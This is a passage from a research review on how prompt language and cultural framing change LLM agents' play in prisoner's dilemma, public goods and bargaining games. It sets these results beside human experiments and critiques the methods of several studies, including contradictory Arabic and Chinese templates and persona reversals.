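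Evidence for the partner explanation comes mainly from settings where language marks a group. Clist and Verschoor describe an experiment in Spain by Espinosa, Fatas and Ubeda, who told players which language people in the next room were using. In the Basque Country, where language is tied to a conflict over identity, players contributed less to the wider public good when the rooms used different languages. In Valencia, which has no such active conflict, the difference was not significant.

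*Thinking in Chinese vs. Thinking in English* (2010) reports that bilingual players were more trusting and more trustworthy in Chinese than in English, but that language made no difference in dictator games. This would make sense if language changes what people expect from a partner, since a dictator doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. However, Clist and Verschoor point out that the experiment had only 63 students. Each made at least 31 decisions, and significant differences appeared only in the seventh, eighth and ninth of ten games, so tiredness or the order of games may have contributed.

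### Cultural cues without a change of language

Pictures can evoke a culture without making the task harder to understand. In *Dynamic Influences of Culture on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wong and Hong (2005) showed Chinese-American participants Chinese icons, American icons or, as a control, geometric figures before having them play a prisoner's dilemma. Among participants who played with friends, those shown Chinese icons cooperated more than those shown American icons.

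Difficulty cannot explain this result. Players already knew who their partner was, so they did not learn that from the icons. But the icons may have changed what players expected a friend to do, so the experiment favours the norms explanation but is not conclusive. For LLM agents, the closest parallel is an English prompt that mentions a culture's symbols but gives the agent no nationality.

An explicit reminder can also affect people more than the language it is written in. In an experiment on charitable giving in Morocco, which Clist and Verschoor also discuss, Lambarraa and Riener used Arabic to remind people of their religious duties. People gave even more when the text was in French but quoted two relevant verses from the Qur'an. So if a translated prompt also adds a proverb or a religious greeting, researchers can't tell whether the translation or the addition changed the agent's play.

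### Giving the game a local name

In the best-known framing experiments, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) changed little more than the name of a prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated less when it was called the "Wall Street Game" than when it was called the "Community Game", although the payoffs were identical. Players may infer from the name what is proper or what others are likely to do, so the norms and partner explanations both apply. The effect of framing also varies between populations. Hayashi and colleagues (1999) found that certain changes of framing strongly affected cooperation among Japanese students but not among Americans.

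The Maasai trust game mentioned earlier comes from Cronk (2007), *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*. In the study, 100 Maasai men in Kenya played 50 games, and each man started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give money to the second, the experimenter tripled the gift, and the second player decided how much to return. In half of the games, both players also heard a single sentence that gave the local frame, "This is an osotua game."

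*Osotua* means "umbilical cord". Partners in an osotua relationship ask only for what they need and give only what the other needs, and a gift creates no debt. With the osotua sentence, first players gave 31% of their money, compared with 38% in the standard game, and second players returned 25.5% of what they had, compared with 32.5%. First players expected to get back 64 shillings instead of 90.

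The relationship between the two players' gifts suggests that this was not a loss of trust. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share to partners who had given less, as though a small gift were a sign of need. The standard games had no such pattern, and first players who gave more expected more in return, as investors would. Cronk concludes that the sentence had changed what a gift meant. Tests of models should therefore also record how each agent responds to its partner.

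The statistical evidence is modest. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach, but the fall in first players' gifts was still not significant. The clearest result pools all 100 gifts as if they were independent, although they came from only 50 pairs of players. Players also received the standard or osotua version depending on when they arrived, which Cronk considers essentially random.

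Players can also supply a frame themselves. The Orma likened the public goods game to a *harambee*, or community collection, and called it "the harambee game". Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma had not compared to a harambee. This suggests that they were following a rule for harambees rather than a general habit of generosity. But Ensminger, who ran the games, had no comparison group playing under another name, so Gerkey (2013), in *Cooperation in Context*, calls the link speculative.

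Gerkey tested the idea with 70 people from two villages of salmon fishers and reindeer herders in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Each player received 200 rubles, about half a day's wage, and could contribute to a fund that the experimenter doubled and divided among four people. Gerkey called it a "group fund" in one version of the game. In the others, he named it after a *sovkhoz* (a Soviet-era state farm) or an *obshchina* (a newer kind of collective that many indigenous people have founded). He expected these names to remind people of working together and so raise contributions.

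Contributions fell instead, from 97.4% of players' money in the standard version, which used the name "group fund", to 87.5% for the "sovkhoz fund" and 83.2% for the "obshchina fund". This drop is uncertain because the difference between the standard and obshchina versions just missed the usual threshold for significance, and because both villages played the standard version first. Contributions also seemed to depend more on what players expected others to give in the sovkhoz and obshchina versions, but this result was only marginally significant.

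A local name can also make a game more familiar without making people more generous. Gerkey cites an experiment by Lesorogol with the Samburu of Kenya, who played a dictator game about either money or sharing food. In the food version, players' gifts closely matched Samburu rules for sharing food, while gifts in the money version varied more from person to person.

In Kamchatka, players brought local context even to the standard game. Across all three versions, 83% of players said the game resembled situations in their daily lives. One woman told Gerkey that players would discuss their contributions afterwards, despite the promise of confidentiality, and that she had worried about what people would think if she gave nothing. Almost everyone in the standard version gave all their money, so a local name could hardly raise contributions. The same problem would arise with a model that contributes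 nearly everything under neutral wording.

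## Translated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games

Testing the effect of language is easier with a model than with bilingual people, because the same model can play in every language any number of times. In the experiments below, agents play without talking to each other, and the researchers meant to change only the language of the prompt.

### Five languages in February 2025

Buscemi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with their FAIRGAME software. They used Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The game had 18 versions, which combined three payoff tables, three pairings of personas (both cooperative, both selfish, or one of each), and whether or not the agents knew the number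 of rounds. Each model played each version ten times in each language, for a total of 3,600 games and 72,000 decisions.

The results are measured in penalties, so lower is better. Penalties were generally lowest in English, especially for GPT-4 and Claude when agents did not know how long the game would last. They were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral Large, and varied a lot in French and Arabic.

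Low penalties suggest cooperation, but they do not measure it directly. In the standard version, a pair's penalties in one round add up to 4 if both agents cooperate, 10 if only one does and 12 if neither does. A pair that cooperates together in half of the rounds and defects together in the other half averages 8 per round. A pair in which one agent always cooperates and the other always defects averages 10, although both pairs have a cooperation rate of 50%. Penalties may therefore be lower in one language because the agents' moves match more often, rather than because they cooperate more.

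The same agents also played the Battle of the Sexes, in which the two players prefer different outcomes but both earn nothing unless they choose the same option. Agents cooperated most in French in this game, whichever model they ran on. Because English had produced the most cooperation in the other game, even this one experiment doesn't support a general ranking of languages.

### The cross-language inconsistency score

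To compare models, Buscemi and colleagues calculate a score for how much each model's results depend on the language:

C = (1/Z) × Mean over b and c of [ Variance over a of ( Mean over d of y ) ]

Here y is a result, such as a penalty, a is the language, b is the pairing of personas, c is whether agents know the number of rounds, and d is the round. The formula first averages the results over the rounds, which gives one number for each language in each condition. It then takes the variance across the five languages in each condition and averages these variances over all conditions. Finally, it divides by Z, the highest value among the tested models, so that the least consistent model scores 1.

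The text calls this score a standard deviation, but the formula uses a variance, which changes how far apart the models seem. Suppose one model's average penalties in the five languages are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another's are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. The second model's results are spread twice as widely. The first model would score 0.5 if the formula used standard deviations, but it scores 0.25 with variances.

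Because the formula divides by Z, a score of 1 means only that a model was the worst of its group, and adding another model can change every model's score. The formula also doesn't correct for chance. A model that plays erratically will have different averages in different languages even if language has no effect on it. Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, but its results also varied a lot when it repeated the same game in the same language, so part of its high score may be noise.

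### Five newer models

Han and colleagues ran the same kind of game, with the same five languages and ten payoff scales, on Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B and three smaller commercial models: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. This table averages their published cooperation rates over the ten scales, so each figure for a model is based on 400 games.

| Cooperation rate (%) | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
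|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 23.5 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.8 | 66.1 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71.1 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.2 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 84.0 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Average of the five | 62.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 54.7 |

Claude cooperated most in Chinese, GPT in English, Gemini in Arabic and Grok in Vietnamese. Qwen cooperated about equally often in English, Vietnamese and Chinese. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated most in Arabic and least in Vietnamese. (Its results are in an appendix because its provider labels that version as provisional.)

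The averages in the bottom row hide nearly all of this variation. They differ by at most 8 points across the five languages, while individual models vary by 10 to 34 points. Average cooperation is a little higher in English, but mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano. Without that model, all five averages lie between 57 and 59%.

Chance cannot explain the larger gaps. Han and colleagues report margins of error mostly between 2 and 5 points either way for groups of 200 games, and these figures are based on twice as many games. When they repeated part of the Gemini 3.5 experiment, the model's cooperation rates changed by between 0.2 and 3.8 points. The program counts unreadable replies as defections, but this cannot explain Gemini's differences because Gemini never gave an unreadable reply. For the other models, Han and colleagues did not keep records showing how unreadable replies were distributed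 across languages.

But each language had only one template. Playing 400 games with it gives a precise rate for that text, but another equally good Vietnamese translation might give a different one. Claude's low rate in Vietnamese could come from the language or from a single phrase in the template.

The ranking of languages also depends on the size of the payoffs. When the largest penalty in the prompt was 0.1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 75% of decisions in French and 45% in English. When it was 10, the rates were 55% in French and 86% in English. A researcher who tested only one of these scales would have found a gap of about 30 points between the languages, with its direction depending on the scale.

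### Contradictory instructions in Arabic and Chinese

The Arabic and Chinese columns are hard to interpret because those templates, as noted earlier, describe penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. An agent could resolve the contradiction by treating the penalties as rewards. These are the agent's own payoffs at the standard scale:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
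| Agent cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 6 |

If the numbers are penalties, defecting is better for the agent in both columns, since 0 is less than 2 and 6 is less than 10. If they are rewards, cooperating is better in both. The prompt calls the two choices "Option A" and "Option B", so the names don't reveal the mistake.

The misread game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the options have swapped roles. The agents get 2 each if both choose Option B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and 6 each if both choose Option A, which they count as defection. A selfish agent that misread the game would choose B, which the program would record as cooperation, while an agent trying to help both sides would choose A, which the program would record as defection. The mistake could therefore raise or lower the measured cooperation rate, depending on the model and its persona.

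This may be why the Arabic and Chinese results follow no common pattern. Arabic is the most cooperative language for Gemini 3.5 and the least cooperative for GPT and Grok. The averages don't show whether any model misread the game, because the mistake could raise or lower cooperation. Correcting the sentence and running the game again in both languages would be a fairly simple test.

The English, French and Vietnamese prompts do not have this contradiction, so they can still be compared, and the pattern differs by model. Claude and GPT cooperated least in Vietnamese, while Gemini and Grok cooperated most in it. Comparisons between payoff scales within a single language are also valid, because only the numbers change. So are comparisons between models within a language, although in Arabic and Chinese these partly measure how each model handles a contradictory prompt. Comparing Arabic or Chinese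 with any other language does not isolate the effect of language.

Han and colleagues report that their template files are byte-identical to those distributed with FAIRGAME. Unless Buscemi and colleagues changed the files after their own experiment, their Arabic and Chinese agents received the same contradictory instructions. Buscemi and colleagues suggested that linguistic or cultural differences made the game hard to interpret in French and Arabic, but the contradictory instructions are a simpler explanation for Arabic. Their inconsistency score includes both Arabic and Chinese, so it may partly measure how models react to the mistake. The high penalties in Vietnamese need another explanation.

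Checking a translation may not catch such a mistake. An earlier version of Han and colleagues' paper, which covers older models, states that native speakers reviewed the templates, with back-translation, and that every language version tells agents lower penalties are better. Either the researchers used different files then, or the review missed the problem. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, by many of the same people, mixes the two readings. It lists these penalties as if they were rewards but still calls Option A defection.

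A model can also misunderstand a prompt whose template is correct. In that paper's own prisoner's dilemma, which was run in English and Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to seek out high penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small. The researchers think it misinterpreted the size of the numbers.

### Personas that work backwards

In each condition of the experiment by Han and colleagues, half of the agents had the "cooperative" persona and half the "selfish" one, so the rates in the table above are averages of two very different groups. The gap was largest for Qwen, whose agents cooperated in 7% of decisions when told they were cooperative and in 80% when told they were selfish. Its average of 44% is far from both rates. Qwen's averages differ little between languages, but the differences may be larger within each persona.

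All five models showed the reversal at the two smallest scales, where no number in the prompt is above 1. Qwen and Grok also showed it at every other scale. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini 3.5 followed their personas, and GPT-5.4 Nano's persona made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the sixth model, always followed its persona.

Han and colleagues suspect that the prompt's story is ambiguous. Police are questioning two partners in crime, so a "cooperative" prisoner could be one who stays loyal to the partner or one who helps the police. Helping the police betrays the partner, so it counts as defection. This ambiguity would explain why Qwen and Grok reverse the personas throughout, but not why Claude and Gemini 3.5 do so only when the numbers are small.

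The faulty templates could also reverse a persona, but they cannot alone explain Qwen's reversal. Even if every selfish agent had always cooperated and every cooperative agent had always defected in Arabic and Chinese, selfish agents would still have had to cooperate about 54 points more than cooperative ones in the other three languages to produce Qwen's overall gap of 73 points. The reversals for Claude and GPT are smaller, and the faulty templates in those two languages could in principle explain them entirely.

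Comparisons between languages also depend on how the persona was translated. The word for "cooperative" may more strongly suggest helping the police in one language than in another, so a difference between French and Vietnamese play could come from that one adjective. Running the game without personas, or with a story that doesn't involve police, would help rule this out.

### Language, model and payoff scale compared

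Han and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in cooperation is associated with each part of the design. They used 250 averages, one for each combination of five models, five languages and ten scales.

| Source of variation | What it captures | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models cooperate more than others overall | 45.4% |
| Language | Some languages produce more cooperation on average across models | 1.5% |
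| Payoff scale | Some scales produce more cooperation on average across models | 5.8% |
| Model and language together | Languages affect models differently | 17.0% |
| Model and scale together | Scales affect models differently | 17.9% |
| Language and scale together | Scales affect languages differently | 3.6% |
| Remainder | Everything else | 8.7% |

The figure in the second row is small because the models' responses to language cancel out when averaged, as they do in the bottom row of the earlier table. For someone who uses only one model, the sum of the second and fourth rows, 18.5%, is more relevant than this average. That is substantial, but less than half of the 45.4% associated with the choice of model.

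The earlier version of the paper, based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and three small open models, concluded that the language of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. The newer results do not support this as a general claim. The 18.5% also includes the two faulty templates. In a similar calculation from the published rates, the variance between languages within a model is about two fifths of the variance between models when all five languages are included, and about one seventh when only English, French and Vietnamese, which have sound templates, are included.

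Rescaling the payoffs should not change cooperation, so the effect of payoff scale is a useful baseline. This table gives the gap between each model's highest and lowest cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Across all five languages | Across English, French and Vietnamese | Across ten payoff scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 34.0 | 22.9 | 24.3 |
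| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.2 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 63.6 |

A gap across ten conditions tends to be larger than a gap across three, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, Claude's cooperation changed far more with the language than with the scale, which makes it the best candidate for a real effect of wording or language. Grok's changed much more with the scale. For Gemini 3.5, the gap between the three sound languages is about 5 points, not much more than the largest change between two runs of the same experiment.

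Grok's response to the payoff scale is hard to interpret as a strategy. In English, it cooperated in 14% of decisions at the smallest scale and in every decision when the standard penalties were multiplied by 10. The rate fell to 72% when they were multiplied by 100, then returned to 100% at 1,000. The same dip appears in French. Grok also accounts for most of the scale's average effect, which falls from 5.8% to 0.9% of the variance when Grok is excluded and is no longer significant in this analysis. The other models still respond to the scale, but each does so differently.

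People also react to higher stakes, but Han and colleagues point out that the effects are usually modest, even with real money, and occur when the stakes become large compared with a person's income. Much of the change in the models' behavior occurred at or below the standard scale, between numbers such as 0.1 and 10 that no human player would treat as meaningfully different stakes, so the models are probably not just copying how people respond to money.

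How the numbers are written does not seem to be the main cause. Writing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, while multiplying them by ten in the same format changed it by nearly 10. Much of the effect appears on the first move, when the agent has seen only the instructions. Grok's first-move cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales, so its reaction to the scale does not depend on how the partner plays.

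Han and colleagues also compared the models with a standard simulation from evolutionary game theory, in which 100 players use fixed strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more. Larger payoffs strengthen this tendency, which favours defection. As the payoffs increase, the share of players who always defect grows from 27% to 100%. Among the LLM agents, the share whose play most resembled constant defection fell from 44% to 28%, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The simulation does not include language, so it predicts identical play in all five languages. The researchers present the contrast between the simulation and the models as a description, not as evidence of what the models prefer, since the wording of the prompt could also produce it.

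### Public goods games in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports a ten-round public goods game in which three agents each decide every round whether to put 10 units into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divides it equally among the three. An agent who contributes gets back 3.67, 6.67 or 9.67 of its own 10 units, so it always loses something by contributing, but only 0.33 units at the highest factor. If all three contribute, each gains 1, 10 or 19 units. Changing this factor changes the incentives, unlike rescaling.

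Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o played the public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In both languages, all three contributed more when the multiplication factor was higher, which suggests that they understood at least the basic incentive in Vietnamese too. Contributions usually began higher in English and declined gradually. In Vietnamese, they often fell sharply in the first few rounds and ended lower.

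The gap appeared almost entirely among agents with a cooperative persona. Selfish agents contributed in about 2% of decisions or fewer in either language, so their rates could barely differ. Among cooperative agents, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, Claude's gap was moderate, and Mistral's rates were nearly the same in both languages. The largest gap was 29 points. The paper concludes that English produced substantially more cooperation in all three models, but its result for Mistral contradicts this.

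The experiment is also small. The researchers planned ten runs per condition, but their averages use six runs for GPT-4o and eight for Claude. With six runs, each round's average comes from 18 choices. The three agents in a group also react to each other, so one early defection can lower the rest of that group's contributions. Averages of six or eight groups can still differ by chance, although the researchers argue that the differences are not random because they persist after averaging over several runs. The 29 points should therefore be treated as a rough figure.

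The prompt also gives cooperative agents conflicting instructions. The English version tells each agent to maximise its personal payoff, which in this game means never contributing. A slightly firmer translation of either this instruction or the "cooperative" persona could change which one the agent follows. Selfish agents face no such conflict, so this would explain why the languages differed only for cooperative ones.

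English and Vietnamese are the best pair for comparing studies, because neither language's prompt contains the contradictory instructions. In Han and colleagues' later experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in English by 18 points and GPT-5.4 Nano by 23. Grok cooperated more in Vietnamese by about 10 points and Gemini 3.5 by about 5, while Qwen showed almost no difference. The three small open models in the earlier version of the paper were also relatively cooperative in Vietnamese.

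The Claude and GPT models cooperated less in Vietnamese in both the public goods game and the later prisoner's dilemma, although the models came from different generations. This might reflect how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but two models from each company are too few to tell. Vietnamese prompts did not move most models in the same direction, which they probably would have done if every model had learned a norm of cooperation from Vietnamese text.

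### Cultural explanations for opposite results

Besides measuring cooperation rates, some of these papers try to identify the strategy behind an agent's moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trains a classifier to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats a move if the partner cooperated and changes it otherwise. The paper applies the classifier to games recorded with FAIRGAME in all five languages.

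The paper's two descriptions of its results conflict. According to the main text, constant defection is most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, while English and Chinese favour win-stay-lose-shift. According to an appendix, constant defection is most common in English, constant cooperation is most common in Vietnamese, and Chinese stands out for tit-for-tat, which the main text lists as relatively rare in Chinese.

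The main text suggests that the pattern it describes may reflect cultural priors in the training data, while the appendix links English defection to individualism and Vietnamese cooperation to collectivist norms. At most one of the two patterns can be right, yet both explanations sound reasonable. A cultural explanation that researchers propose after seeing the results is therefore weak evidence, particularly when two of the five languages probably came with contradictory instructions.

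The strategy labels are uncertain too. Against a partner who always cooperates, an agent that always cooperates makes the same moves as one that plays tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, so no classifier could tell them apart. In their later experiment, Han and colleagues checked how often the moves fitted a strategy's rule. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat, and 97% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift, fitted none of the four rules exactly, and the classifier had assigned the nearest one. Showing that Chinese prompts make a model reciprocate, for example, would require longer games and partners whose moves the researchers control.

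## Bargaining in different languages

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can only cooperate or defect. Bargaining also shows how much an agent asks for, which offers it refuses and how much it concedes. Bargaining agents talk to each other, so changing the language changes their conversation as well as their instructions.

Agents, like bilingual people, may bargain differently in two languages because they follow different norms in each or find one harder to understand. Their style of talk may also differ between the languages and change how the other side reacts. A different norm should already show in the first offer. Poor understanding should make play more erratic and lead to mistakes that hurt the agent itself. Style can only matter once the two sides have exchanged messages.

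### Dividing 100 tokens in four languages

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran three games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. They used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now several generations old. Each model played each of the others in both roles, 30 times per game and language, for 4,320 games in total. In their version of the ultimatum game, the players can keep bargaining after the first offer.

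| Ultimatum game | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer, out of 100 | 43.31 | 45.08 | 43.20 | 37.96 |
| Acceptance by the second player | 93.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| First player's average payoff | 62.09 | 59.42 | 58.64 | 63.29 |
| Second player's average payoff | 36.25 | 36.97 | 35.25 | 33.38 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 98.3% | 96.4% | 93.9% | 96.7% |

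The last row follows from the payoffs. The players receive the 100 tokens only if they reach a deal, so average payoffs that add up to 98.3 mean that 98.3% of games ended in a deal. The acceptance rates are lower, probably because they leave out games in which the first player accepted a counter-offer. Many of the extra refusals in the Indian languages therefore only prolonged the bargaining. In Gujarati, 22 of 360 games ended without a deal, compared with 6 in English, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Punjabi had 12 such games, and its difference from English could be due to chance.

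The comparison with English is flawed. All the system prompts were in English, but only those for the other languages included the instruction "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." An agent could take "accordingly" as a request to imitate a Punjabi trader, which would make the instruction more like the descriptions that *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) uses to simulate cultures. Comparing the Indian languages with each other avoids this problem, because their prompts differ in only one word. First offers in Punjabi were 5 tokens lower than in Gujarati and 7 lower than in Hindi, and both differences are statistically clear.

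Sinha and colleagues also repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings of the sentence and with a version written in the language itself. Punjabi had the lowest first offers in all four runs, but they were only 1.6 to 5.4 tokens below the English ones, and the difference was significant in only two runs. Acceptance in Punjabi was 87% with the original sentence and 69 to 76% with the other three versions. Acceptance in English stayed at 92 or 93%, but the English games had no sentence to reword. Games in the Indian languages were longer than English ones with the original sentence and shorter with the native-language version, so the results don't support a general conclusion about length.

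Such sensitivity to wording is common. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for a multiple-choice answer instead of an open one significantly changed models' choices in about half of the behavioural games tested. The games tested included the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

The low Punjabi offers come before any reply, so a different style of talk cannot explain them. They could reflect a different norm of fairness or a prediction that low offers will meet less resistance. The average of 38 tokens is only slightly below the 40 to 50% that students offer in most cities, and there is no human benchmark for Punjabi speakers here. Sinha and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about people. Weaker command of Punjabi may also contribute, since first offers varied more from game to game in all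 three Indian languages than in English.

The first player earned 22 to 30 tokens more than the second on average in every language. This was true even in Gujarati, where the first player came out ahead in only 45% of games, leaving out ties, compared with 53% in English.

### A fixed sum and mutual gains

In the second game, a seller and a buyer agree on a price. The seller's minimum is 20 below the buyer's maximum, and the price divides this surplus between them. Sellers kept 7.1 of the 20 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages. The difference was not significant. In every language, at least 97% of games ended in a sale.

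These averages combine very different results from individual models. As a seller in English, GPT-4o kept 19.1 to 20.0, depending on its opponent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept less than 1. In Gujarati, GPT-4o's share fell to 13.3 to 16.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost up to 2.0 on average by selling below its own minimum. The overall average still rose slightly, so the two Claude models must have done better as sellers in Gujarati than in English. Selling at a loss suggests poor understanding rather than generosity, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was already a weak seller in English.

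In both of these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a tougher stance brings a larger share but risks losing the deal. Bargaining can also create value if the two sides want different things. For example, if one player has only stone but needs wood, and the other has only wood but needs stone, a swap helps both. In such games, agents that explore more trades might earn more together, even if doing so only delays agreement when they are dividing a fixed sum.

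Sinha and colleagues believe they see such a contrast in their third game, in which players exchange two kinds of resources. Agents traded an average of 16.1 units in English and between 18.6 and 18.8 in the other languages, a significant difference that the researchers describe as richer exploration. However, each player's payoff is the number of units it holds at the end, and the two payoffs always total 60. Swapping five units of one kind for five of the other benefits nobody, so the extra trade created no value. The game cannot test whether language helps agents find mutual gains, because that would require players to value the resources differently.

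The agents in these games also had to answer without reasoning first. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) ran three negotiation games in English, German and Italian and found that letting models reason before they answered significantly improved the results, by 31.4% for GPT-5. Reasoning first might also prevent some of the mistakes in Gujarati. The open-weight models in that study reasoned in English even when they negotiated in German or Italian.

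### Second-hand sales in English and Korean

A more recent experiment shows when negotiations in different languages begin to diverge. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate 12 sales based on American classified ads, for items such as bikes, phones and furniture. Each side had a private target price. The seller always opened at the advertised price, and the two then took turns for up to 16 messages. The buyer was cooperative, headstrong or had no persona, and in half of the negotiations the seller urgently needed cash. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 432 negotiations. Two of the English ones failed for technical reasons.

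The Korean agents reached a deal in 77.3% of negotiations and the English agents in 52.5%. The Korean rate was higher for 11 of the 12 items, and every negotiation over the twelfth succeeded in both languages.

To see where the gap came from, suppose the buyer's target is $100 and the seller's is $200. On this scale, buyers' first offers differed by about $2 between the languages, which is within the margin of error. Sellers then came down about $35 more in Korean than in English, while buyers went up about $9 less. The two sides therefore ended about $29 closer together.

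Prices were also lower in Korean, but the overall comparison is unreliable because it covers only the negotiations that succeeded, and these were not the same in both languages. The comparison is more reliable for cooperative buyers, since nearly all of them reached a deal in either language. In the example, a cooperative buyer would have paid $194 in English and $170 in Korean. If the seller needed cash, the prices would have been $175 and $143.

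Opening offers were similar in English and Korean, which counts against the idea that the agents had a different sense of a fair starting price in each language. They may still have followed different norms about how readily to concede, since those would appear only later in the bargaining. Weaker command of Korean is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the agents misread either version, it was probably the English one. The buyer's target was below the seller's, so no deal could meet both, yet many buyers in the English version treated their target as a hard limit and walked away.

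Eom and Khandwekar suggest that politeness caused the gap. They had another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, label each message, and found that Korean sellers softened 11.7% of their refusals, counter-offers and similar moves, compared with 3.6% for English sellers. But nearly nine in ten such moves by Korean sellers were still blunt, and only informal spot checks support the labels. Sellers may also be politer when a negotiation is going well, so the politeness could be a result of the concessions. In their abstract, Eom and Khandwekar present this analysis as the reason for the gap, but in the main text they say more cautiously that the labels do not establish a mechanism.

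### What "headstrong" does in each language

The experiment also tested whether a persona has the same effect in both languages. The researchers repeated all the negotiations with Qwen3.7 Flash in both roles.

| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal (%) | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative buyer | 98.6 | 98.6 | 48.6 | 63.9 |
| Buyer without a persona | 25.0 | 73.6 | 22.2 | 36.1 |
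| Headstrong buyer | 34.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 | 45.8 |
| All buyers | 52.5 | 77.3 | 34.7 | 48.6 |

With Gemini, telling the buyer to be headstrong raised the deal rate by 9 percentage points in English but lowered it by 14 in Korean. A developer who tested the instruction only in English would wrongly expect it to raise the deal rate in Korean too.

The wording of the instruction may explain this. It tells the buyer to hold to its target and to concede "only when it seems necessary to avoid losing the deal entirely." In English, a buyer without a persona often left as soon as the seller would not meet its target, so permission to concede late could make it more flexible. In Korean, most negotiations without a persona already ended in a deal, so the same instruction could make the buyer tougher. The effect of "headstrong" would then depend on how the agent bargains in that language without it.

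Translation could also change the strength of an instruction, as Eom and Khandwekar acknowledge. But the Korean persona text is at least as strict as the English, since it allows the buyer to concede only when the deal is about to collapse, and even then slowly. Buyers without a persona, who received no such text, showed the largest gap between the languages. A more likely cause is the sentence that gives each agent its target price, which may sound more like a fixed limit in English. Telling the agents explicitly whether they may go beyond the target would test this.

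Qwen also reached more deals in Korean, by 13.9 points, though this estimate is uncertain (interval 0 to 28.7). Again, its first offers barely differed between the languages, but its sellers conceded more in Korean. The headstrong instruction raised Qwen's share of deals by about 10 points in both languages, so the reversal of the instruction's effect may be specific to Gemini.

Because the buyer and seller always used the same language, the results do not show which of them caused the gap. Pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse, would help separate their effects. Which side a user is on matters a great deal, because the concessions that get a Korean-speaking buyer a cheaper bike also reduce what the seller receives.

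### Split-or-steal, dictator and trust games

In split-or-steal, two players talk and then each choose to share a prize or try to take all of it. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave the game the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and ran 160 sessions of 15 rounds between small open models and GPT-4.1 mini. Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Every session was in European Portuguese, so this result doesn't show whether language affects cooperation, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment in English.

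No study seems to have compared languages in dictator or trust games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that LLM agents often prefer a fair division in the dictator game, but that the system prompt significantly influences how much they give. In a repeated trust game, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 returned 51% of what it could, compared with 34% for people and 17 to 21% for Bard and Claude.

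A dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer, would be especially useful in Punjabi because it would show whether agents still give less than they do in Hindi.

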